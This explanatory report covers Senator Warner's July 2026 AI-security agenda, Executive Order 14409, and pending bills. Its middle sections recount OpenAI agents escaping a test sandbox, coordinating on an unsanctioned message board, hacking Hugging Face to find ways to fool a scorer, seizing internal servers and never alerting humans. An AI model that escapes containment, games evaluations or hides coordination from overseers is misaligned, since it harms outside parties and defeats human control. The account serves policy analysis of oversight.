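# Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 meetings with Sam Altman and Jensen Huang on AI security

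## Who is Mark Warner, and what was Washington deciding about AI in July 2026?

In the last week of July 2026, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the US Senate Intelligence Committee, was due to hold private talks with the AI executives Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The same day, Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would require secure testing of the most advanced AI models before deployment. The Trump administration was days away from its own deadline for a voluntary review system.

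A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human direction. Developers test agents in a test environment, or sandbox, which is a closed computer system that the model should not be able to leave. Containment means keeping a model's actions within the systems it has permission to use. It gets harder as models get better at finding software flaws, because test environments rely largely on software to confine the model.

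An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. News reports often call these models open-source. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models on servers under their control and can switch them off. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, even if pre-deployment testing (checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release) missed a problem.

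### The senator and the two executives

Warner came to politics from the technology business. He co-founded the company that became Nextel, a mobile phone operator, and invested in hundreds of start-ups, according to *Sen. Mark Warner*, a profile by IPAC, an international network of legislators concerned with China. He was governor of Virginia from 2002 to 2006 and won his Senate seat in 2008. *Senator Warner bio* (2026), his office's official biography, lists him as vice chairman of the Select Committee on Intelligence and a member of the Finance, Banking, Budget and Rules committees. He also founded and co-chairs the Senate Cybersecurity Caucus, an informal group of senators. His Banking seat is relevant because that committee handles export controls, the legal tool that the Commerce Department used on Anthropic's models in June.

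He was also running for re-election and had made AI a defining issue of the race, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*. Virginia has the country's most established cluster of data centres, and state lawmakers were considering repealing the tax breaks that helped build it. Warner opposed a moratorium on data centres and kept his distance from his party's progressive wing on AI, but he warned that the technology's effects could be catastrophic. Democrats were in the Senate minority in July. In November, Warner won a fourth term by nearly 23 points and predicted a 56-44 Democratic majority in the new Senate, according to Virginia Scope's *Warner does not commit to Schumer as Democratic leader* (2026).

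Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Huang co-founded and runs Nvidia, which designs the chips that much of the industry uses to train and run its models, so he gains when more people build and use AI, whoever makes the model. OpenAI earns its money mainly by selling access to its own models. The two men therefore had different commercial stakes in any rule about who may release which models.

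### What the vice chairman can do alone

The Senate Intelligence Committee's founding resolution, reprinted in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, gives it oversight of the Central Intelligence Agency, the Director of National Intelligence, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the intelligence work of the Pentagon, the FBI and the departments of State, Justice and the Treasury. The committee also writes the bills that authorise their spending. The resolution does not list AI companies, and the committee is interested in them mostly because the agencies use frontier models and watch for foreign governments that might steal or misuse them. The link became more direct in June 2026, when President Trump gave the NSA a leading part in judging which models were powerful enough to need review.

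The majority leader of the Senate picks the committee's chairman, and the minority leader picks the vice chairman, who presides when the chairman is away. *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025), which the committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, placed in the Congressional Record, entitles every member, including Warner, to see all papers that the committee receives from any source. Warner can also attend its classified briefings, question officials at its hearings and direct that a witness testify under oath. Like any senator, he can write to cabinet secretaries, introduce bills and invite a chief executive to his office, though the executive can decline.

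Compelling anyone to act requires committee votes, and the majority party holds a one-vote margin on the committee. The clearest case is the subpoena, a legal order to appear or to hand over documents. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate* (2018), a guide to committee rules, distinguishes authorising a subpoena from issuing it, which means signing it and giving it to someone to deliver. Under the Intelligence Committee's rules, Warner, as vice chairman, could have signed a subpoena for Altman, but only after the committee had authorised it. If a witness defied the subpoena, the committee would need another majority vote to ask the Senate to enforce it. The committee can also send a bill to the full Senate only if a majority of members is present and a majority agrees.

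The minority has some leverage short of that. Five members can ask the chairman or vice chairman to authorise an investigation, which cannot begin without such a request. Five members can also call a meeting themselves if the chairman ignores their written request for seven days, but they could still lose any vote held there.

The rules also affect how much the public can find out. The staff director must keep a record of all committee proceedings, and witnesses may check the transcript of their testimony. A meeting in a senator's office is not a committee proceeding, so the guest takes no oath and nobody has to keep a transcript. Outsiders depend on what the people in the room choose to repeat.

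### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, after backing away from an expected version in May over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that the draft would have asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release, and that the final text cut this to 30 days after industry representatives argued that the longer wait would slow their products.

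The full text of the order appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, lead the development of a classified set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models. The agencies use the tests to set a threshold, and the director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore run up to the first limited release,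 although summaries of the order often describe them as running up to the public launch, which may come later.

Trump explicitly ruled out using the order to require a licence or permit for new models. The tests cover only cyber abilities. The order also sets no standard for containing a model while its developer tries it out in-house, the stage at which OpenAI's agent got loose in July.

Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to settle both the tests and the voluntary framework. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress dated 9 July, noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model and provided no new money. It also warned that the framework could leave gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or the review period was too short to find the risks.

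Warner welcomed the order but also criticised it. In the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), issued on the day of the signing, he called it a belated return to something the administration had "hastily dismantled in its first year". He meant President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Warner praised pre-deployment testing "on a collaborative basis" and strongly supported a leading role for the NSA. He said the Intelligence Committee had included a provision for such a role in each of its last three annual authorisation bills, and that Trump's allies had blocked it in 2024 and 2025. He was equally pleased with the plans to share information about software vulnerabilities, but said they could not make up for the administration's cuts to CISA and earlier sharing programmes.

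Warner worried that officials would use the new testing partnerships to press companies into changing their products or terms of service for "partisan or legally questionable objectives". He had in mind the Defense Department's decision earlier in the year to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its systems without restrictions. Warner was endorsing voluntary testing at this point, but the bill he introduced seven weeks later would make it compulsory.

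### The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

Ten days after the signing, the government intervened in the release of a frontier model in a different way. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. About 200 firms, including Nvidia, already had access to Mythos through that programme, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

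On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

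The letter gave no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that officials seemed to have learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The company called the finding narrow and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would "halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted that power to rest on a transparent process set out in statute. Most of the public detail about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the government's reaction was proportionate.

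The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go back to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, as it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then the company had trained a new filter against the reported technique and promised the government expanded early access to future models. Warner and four other Democratic senators later objected that the eighteen days of negotiation had taken place "outside of public view", in a letter his office reproduced in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

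On 26 June, the day Anthropic received its partial reprieve, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had done so at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Fortune (2026) reported that the company described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. Wingrove and Metz wrote that OpenAI had acted under pressure from the administration.

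After more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general release on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a source described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official rejected the phrase, pointed to the executive order's bar on mandatory licensing, and said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". That is a correct reading of the order, but OpenAI had agreed to its limits two weeks after Commerce forced a competitor's best models off the market, which probably played some part in the decision.

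Altman travelled to Washington at the end of July. Semafor reported that he was due to see Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department was helping to lead work on the framework, and that he also expected to meet lawmakers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the company still wanted Congress to pass a national standard.

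The 1 August deadline passed with little made public. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official spoke of continuing discussions with industry about "next steps". On 4 August several large technology companies came to Washington to review what Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, described as the current draft, which suggests that the text could still change. The White House had no plans to publish it, and only companies that might take part would know the details.

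## What happened in the OpenAI breach, and why did it worry people in national security?

Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets, was the first to disclose the July breach, and did so before it knew who had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and moved through it over a weekend. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the passwords and keys that the company's services use. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform or with the software it distributes, but it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data. It had told law enforcement about the breach, but could not identify the model behind the agent, even after reconstructing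 the attack with the help of a Chinese open-weight model.

Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI stated that a combination of its models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026). The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on general release, and an unnamed pre-release model that OpenAI called "even more capable". In the test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, models try to find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the most that the models could do, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that keep its public models away from high-risk cyber work. The agent left its test environment, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face in search of the test's solutions. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity, and that Hugging Face was already containing it when the two companies made contact.

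Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated. He saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to FOX Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Forlini (2026) reported on 24 July, in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, that former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman had called for fuller disclosure. OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete.

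The same day, Reuters published *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), citing people familiar with the investigation. According to the article, the intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI realised its own agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. Hugging Face had already called the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story had "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any.

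Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduced its summary. The summary covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including preparations on outside systems before the break-in. The only customer content the agent opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the test. Hugging Face believed the whole intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation".

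On 28 July, Seetharaman, Satter and Cai (2026) reported that the agent had also compromised a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing firm in New York, and used the customer's system as a launchpad. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* said that its own platform was intact. The customer had left an application open to anyone on the internet. In an update the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used publicly exposed login details to enter four accounts on four outside services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It added that the pre-release model was an internal research prototype that it had never planned to release and had now deactivated.

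When Warner was due to meet Altman and Huang, the public account was roughly that a single agent had carried out one serious break-in and that its developer had apparently noticed late.

### What the August reports changed

The largest correction was to the number of agents. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, to examine the incident independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

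OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. The events in it run in a very different order from the one in which the public heard of them:

| Date (2026) | What happened, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. Around this time an internal team sees an agent doing so. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. On-call responders advise that the run need not stop. |
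| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has gained administrator control of an internal service. They take it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network. |
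| 20 July | The two companies compare credentials and connect their cases. |

The dates largely support what Reuters' sources said about OpenAI's late discovery. OpenAI said on 21 July that its security team had found the activity internally. The team did find agents misbehaving on OpenAI's network, but it needed Hugging Face's evidence to establish what the agents had done elsewhere. By then the agents had spent six more days working on OpenAI's systems and had gained full control of a cluster of research computers. In a summary of the findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI conceded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

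The damage at Hugging Face also went further than the company's first notice suggested. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging. One agent altered a private code repository, but the change never reached released software. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. These details are consistent with Hugging Face's finding that its public models were clean and that the agents opened only five customer datasets. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its own customers' data.

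The research prototype carried out most of the breach. In August, OpenAI described the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents.

The outside investigators also revised the explanation of the agents' motive. Many agents had tasks that appeared impossible, and they had already found a way to produce the answers the test required. Wijk and colleagues concluded that these agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the automated scorer, which they expected to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked for this, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

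METR and Redwood took no payment, but they worked at OpenAI for only six days and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators said that, beyond what they noted, it had withheld nothing important to their conclusions. In a letter to Altman on 2 September, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, objected that "hand-picked investigators" with supervised access were no substitute for releasing the logs (Casar, 2026). He complained that OpenAI had still not said whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any government agency, or addressed Reuters' report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests.

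### Why it became a security matter

Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. In August OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents could take "dangerous actions that no human directed". In an earlier letter to Altman, dated 10 August, Rep. Greg Casar and 28 other House members wrote that the implications for national security could be serious if a model had escaped undetected for days and hacked other firms "in defiance of human commands" (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026).

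The delay in noticing alarmed people almost as much as the attack. Marley Smith, an intelligence specialist at the nonprofit World Ethical Data Foundation, asked Reuters whether OpenAI had left the agent unattended or had watched it and failed to contain it. Smith called both possibilities "equally dangerous and alarming". Attribution was also a problem, because governments need to know who attacked before they can respond. For five days the public knew that an AI agent had broken into an American company but did not know whose agent it was. The security writer Bruce Schneier asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company: "This would be an international crisis." His example concerns an accident, but a victim that did not know the source could easily mistake an accident for an attack.

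Hugging Face had no say in the test, but it had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. On 31 July the consumer group Public Citizen and dozens of other organisations made this a central complaint in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026). They pointed out that OpenAI had designed the test environment, set the objectives and controlled the safeguards, and they asked Congress to ensure that outsiders did not bear most of the risk. The harm was limited, so this worry is mostly about what a similar group of agents might reach next time, such as a hospital or a power company.

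The letter's signatories also objected to the lack of "legally binding standards" at the federal level. Casar had similarly called on 22 July for mandatory independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). States had begun to act. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted that Illinois had enacted an AI safety law on 6 July. Laws against hacking already existed, and Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the main federal one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

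OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of discovering it, so a duty to report known attacks on outsiders might have changed little in July. The earlier episodes are a better argument for such a rule, because the public didn't learn until August that agents had reached the internet without permission in May and taken over an internal service by early July. A pre-release review like the one in Executive Order 14409 would probably have missed the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

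Another concern was that people could use the same ability deliberately. OpenAI warned in its August account that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have similar capabilities and that others might use them for attacks. Junade Ali, a cybersecurity expert and fellow of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, told the Washington Examiner that defenders needed better tools as such technology spread to "malicious actors". Neither named a foreign government, but the concern readily extends to governments because intelligence services already spend heavily on breaking into computer networks. Agents that divide up the work and keep going for days would let them attempt more intrusions with fewer people.

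### Was the test or the model at fault?

Some experts thought that talk of a rogue AI understated OpenAI's responsibility. Ali thought the problem was that the company had given an agent built for attack indirect access to the internet. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, was among those who believed OpenAI was wrongly blaming the technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, questioned the design of the test environment and told The Stack that one of the connections OpenAI had allowed was "entirely unnecessary". Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said of the four outside accounts that "the front door was left open" in several cases, The Next Web reported. In an interview with Scientific American, the computer scientist Alan Woodward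 rejected the idea that the agent had run amok.

OpenAI's findings give this view considerable support. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The company had given the agents hard, perhaps impossible, problems and no safe way to give up. It also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, it found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI made these measurements itself, after it knew what to look for.

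Anthropic disclosed a similar failure on 30 July. It said its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Lau and colleagues.

The counterargument is that a faulty test explains why nothing stopped the agents, but not why they attacked an outside company. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the message board as the attack grew, and that more than 90% of them joined in, even though the agents recognised in their written reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical. A few declined. Casar pointed out in his September letter that none alerted a human.

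The behaviour also predates the hacking test. On 8 May, during training, an agent with an ordinary spreadsheet task could not open the files it needed and tried to get round the block on internet access. OpenAI traced the message board to similar episodes that month. It also found that attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training had reinforced the behaviour. A badly configured hacking test cannot explain that. OpenAI blamed both missing safeguards and misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

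Stronger containment would probably have prevented this breach, but it is less certain to work against better models. Researchers told Axios that improved security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last one.

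## What did Warner want the government to do about unsafe AI models?

Warner wanted the National Security Agency to examine the most capable models before the public could use them. His Secure AI Development Act, S.5061, would require developers to give the agency a working copy of each frontier model at least 21 days before release and would fine those that refused. The bill would not let the government stop a release, whatever the agency found.

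The bill was part of a package that Warner called A Framework for America's AI Future (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). The other bills dealt with data centres' energy use and tax breaks, AI agents for consumers, AI-generated sexual abuse images, retraining for displaced workers, and doctoral training.

### The bill came before OpenAI's disclosure

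Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill was not a response to the disclosure. Axios had described the testing requirement before Warner gave his speech that day, and Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that his proposal came before OpenAI's announcement. His prepared remarks, in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), mention neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face.

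On 16 July, Hugging Face had reported an attack by an unidentified AI agent, and Warner could have heard about it. But five days is not long to write a 47-page bill, and he had been working on the subject for at least two years. In May 2024 he and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a forerunner, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bill, which had the same official title about tracking AI incidents and risks.

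On 21 July, Warner based his argument on what AI models could already do. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), the booklet that accompanied the package, cites models that can find and exploit severe software flaws on their own, faster than people can. Warner told the Senate that the worst national security failures often happen when officials recognise a threat but wait for a crisis before acting.

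Two days later, after speaking with OpenAI employees, Warner issued a press statement calling an incident involving the company "precisely why we need secure testing", with government agencies "having visibility throughout the process". According to Belmore (2026), in *Warner unveils AI legislative package*, he told Virginia reporters on a 23 July call that OpenAI's next model had left its test environment and penetrated Hugging Face without being told to. He said anyone who was not "concerned and scared about that" should be. He compared testing before release to safety standards for drugs and cars, and did not want to rely on "the goodwill of some of these tech CEOs". He thought even the Trump administration was moving towards accepting such requirements.

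### Which models the bill covers and who tests them

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs at a high level, or "could be modified" to do so, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the country's economic security, or public health or safety. A system that combines several models can also qualify. The definition sets no minimum for computing power or revenue, so it could cover a small company's model. Because it includes models that "could be modified," a developer could not avoid it by adding safeguards that someone else might remove.

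A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would design the technical evaluations that set the threshold for high performance, and revise them periodically. The board would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The heads of NIST, CISA and the NSA and the secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury would each choose at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including some from AI companies, who could not vote on matters that would directly benefit them or their employers.

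Commerce would have 90 days to set up the board, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing the evaluations. The bill also doesn't delay the duty to hand over models, so for some months developers might have to judge for themselves whether a model was covered.

Reuters reported that companies would have to submit their models to the NSA for testing, and Warner's booklet calls the process "NSA-led". The bill largely supports both descriptions. Developers would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to their models, and the agency would run the secure test-bed. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, could also use the test-bed to learn how a new model might affect their systems before its release. Independent researchers, other federal agencies and firms that maintain software for those operators could do the same. The bill does not list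 any tests that the NSA itself must run.

Developers would have to hand over the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the files and software needed to run it, which ordinary customers don't get. With the weights, NSA staff could run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards to see what it can do without them.

The bill directs the NSA to build the test-bed as far as possible with resources provided under Biden's AI order. That provision looks out of date because the order has been revoked, and it is unclear how much of the infrastructure remains.

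### What happens when a model does badly

The bill sets no pass mark for the test, so a model could not fail it. The director of the NSA would share guidance to help the developer take voluntary steps. The guidance would cover security threats to the model and ways foreign actors could use it to attack critical infrastructure, develop weapons or extend surveillance. The developer could still release the model on schedule without making any changes.

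The law firm King & Spalding described this on 29 July as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. Its *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out several gaps in the bill. A developer would not have to wait for the NSA to finish testing, and the bill does not cover what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days. The bill also has no procedure for disputing the results or for involving the company in a classified review.

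Under the bill, if NIST found that a developer had released a frontier model without giving the NSA access in time, it would notify the Attorney General. The developer would then have seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. After that, it would owe a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without the NSA's guidance. The bill sets no maximum, but the minimum comes to $36.5 million a year, which a company that earns billions could easily pay. Developers would also have to enter each frontier model in a public registry before release, but the bill sets no specific fine for failing to do so.

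A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it, so for those models the 21 days before release would be the only real chance to act on a warning.

### Software flaws and incident reports

Much of the rest of the bill concerns software vulnerabilities. AI models now find so many flaws that the systems for recording them may fall behind. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, NIST would have to plan a reform of its National Vulnerability Database. CISA would start updating the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, a reference system for publicly known flaws. Both systems would also have to cover weaknesses in AI models themselves, such as ways to get round their safeguards. NIST would bring together interested parties to examine whether the usual standards for reporting flaws can handle the volume.

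The government also finds software flaws itself, and agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep a flaw secret for intelligence work. Warner's bill would give them 90 days to assess whether the process suits flaws in AI systems. The Director of National Intelligence would report on whether attackers' use of AI to find flaws changes the case for disclosure. A secret flaw is less useful to the NSA if a rival with a good model will probably find it soon.

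Warner modelled his approach to AI accidents on aviation. He told the Senate that flying had become so safe partly because companies are encouraged to report problems and learn from them before they become disasters. Under his proposal, NIST and CISA would set up a channel within a year for companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics to voluntarily report confirmed or suspected AI incidents. NIST would look for causes and add anonymised accounts to a public database, after consulting the developer about any safety incident. The reports themselves would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws.

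An event would count as a safety incident if it materially increased the danger to people, property or the environment. A near miss could therefore qualify, as it does in aviation.

American pilots have a strong reason to report, because the regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Warner's reporting scheme, which imitates the pilots' system, offers confidentiality but no such waiver, so a company that feared a lawsuit or prosecution might not report.

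### Would the bill have applied to the July breach?

The research prototype that carried out most of the breach would almost certainly have met the definition of a frontier model, since it could break into other companies' systems without human direction. But the 21-day deadline for giving the NSA access is counted back from the day a developer "introduces" the model "into interstate or foreign commerce." OpenAI was testing the prototype in-house and had never planned to release it, so the company would have faced no deadline, no duty to register and no fine.

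The bill does not define "introduces", but the section's heading refers to testing "prior to public release". That makes it hard for a lawyer to argue that the prototype entered commerce when it reached other firms' servers.

OpenAI did release GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the breach. If the bill had been in force, the NSA would have received the model by 18 June, three weeks before its general release on 9 July. If the limited preview of 26 June counted as commerce, the deadline would have been 5 June. The agency might have learned how well the model could attack networks with its safeguards off. But OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, before either deadline, and an NSA test of Sol would not have fixed OpenAI's test environment.

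The incident reporting scheme fits the breach better. The agents' escape in May and their takeover of an internal service by early July probably both met the definition of a safety incident. OpenAI could have reported them, but the bill would not have required it to. Warner had asked for "visibility throughout the process". If he meant all of development, his bill falls well short. It guarantees the government a view of only the last three weeks, and testing before deployment comes too late when a model does harm during development.

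### Two House bills with stronger powers

On 23 July, House members introduced two bills that would let the government intervene more forcefully. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026). The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical means to shut down their models and cut off users, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take measures up to a full shutdown. An appeal to the Secretary would not suspend the order, and ignoring it could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

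An incident would qualify if a model resisted an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring, or pursued a goal that its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct would also qualify if it caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, presents the bill as a response to the July breach and the June dispute over Anthropic's models. But the draft is time-stamped 13 July, so, like Warner's bill, it predates OpenAI's disclosure. It also fits the breach poorly, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means probing a system for weaknesses in a controlled environment. The Department of Homeland Security could argue that OpenAI's agents left the test when they left that environment. Even then, the bill applies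 only to companies that make the technology available to others, which OpenAI never did with the prototype.

The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it makes one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, a separate bill. It would require the very largest developers to hire independent auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. The rule would cover developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The auditors would report at least every six months and examine how the company uses models internally as well as what it releases.

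Developers of frontier models would also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. Losing control of a model counts, even if no harm results. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill by a non-lawyer, takes this to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. The bill does not define loss of control, but this reading is plausible. Under it, the bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the escapes in May, once staff had recognised them.

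The FRONTIER Act would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The July breach fell far below that threshold. The executive branch could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, so Commerce could not use export controls for that purpose, as it may have done with Anthropic in June. The bill would also bar states from imposing new rules on AI developers' risk disclosures, audits and incident reports.

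| | Secure AI Development Act | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Planned release of a frontier model | Serious incident outside testing | Developer's size for audits; a safety incident for reports; imminent catastrophic risk for emergency orders |
| Responsible agency | NSA, with NIST and the Attorney General | Department of Homeland Security, through CISA | Department of Commerce, with licensed private auditors |
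| Power over the model | None beyond access and voluntary guidance | Order restrictions or a shutdown | Suspend development, release or internal use |
| Largest daily fine | No maximum; at least $100,000 | $20 million | $10 million, with prison for wilful breaches of an order |
| Prototype under internal test | Does not apply | Probably does not apply | Reporting and audit duties probably apply |

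### Objections to mandatory testing

The Trump administration preferred voluntary testing, and companies had complained that long reviews would slow their products. King & Spalding noted that leading AI firms had proposed an industry body to oversee safety, modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Supporters of a legal duty can point out that a voluntary system binds only developers that choose to join. The 21 days in Warner's bill are also fewer than the 30 that Executive Order 14409 allows, and a company could use that time for its own final checks. Within the industry, Lau and colleagues reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported mandatory safety testing of all "sufficiently capable" models, whether open or closed.

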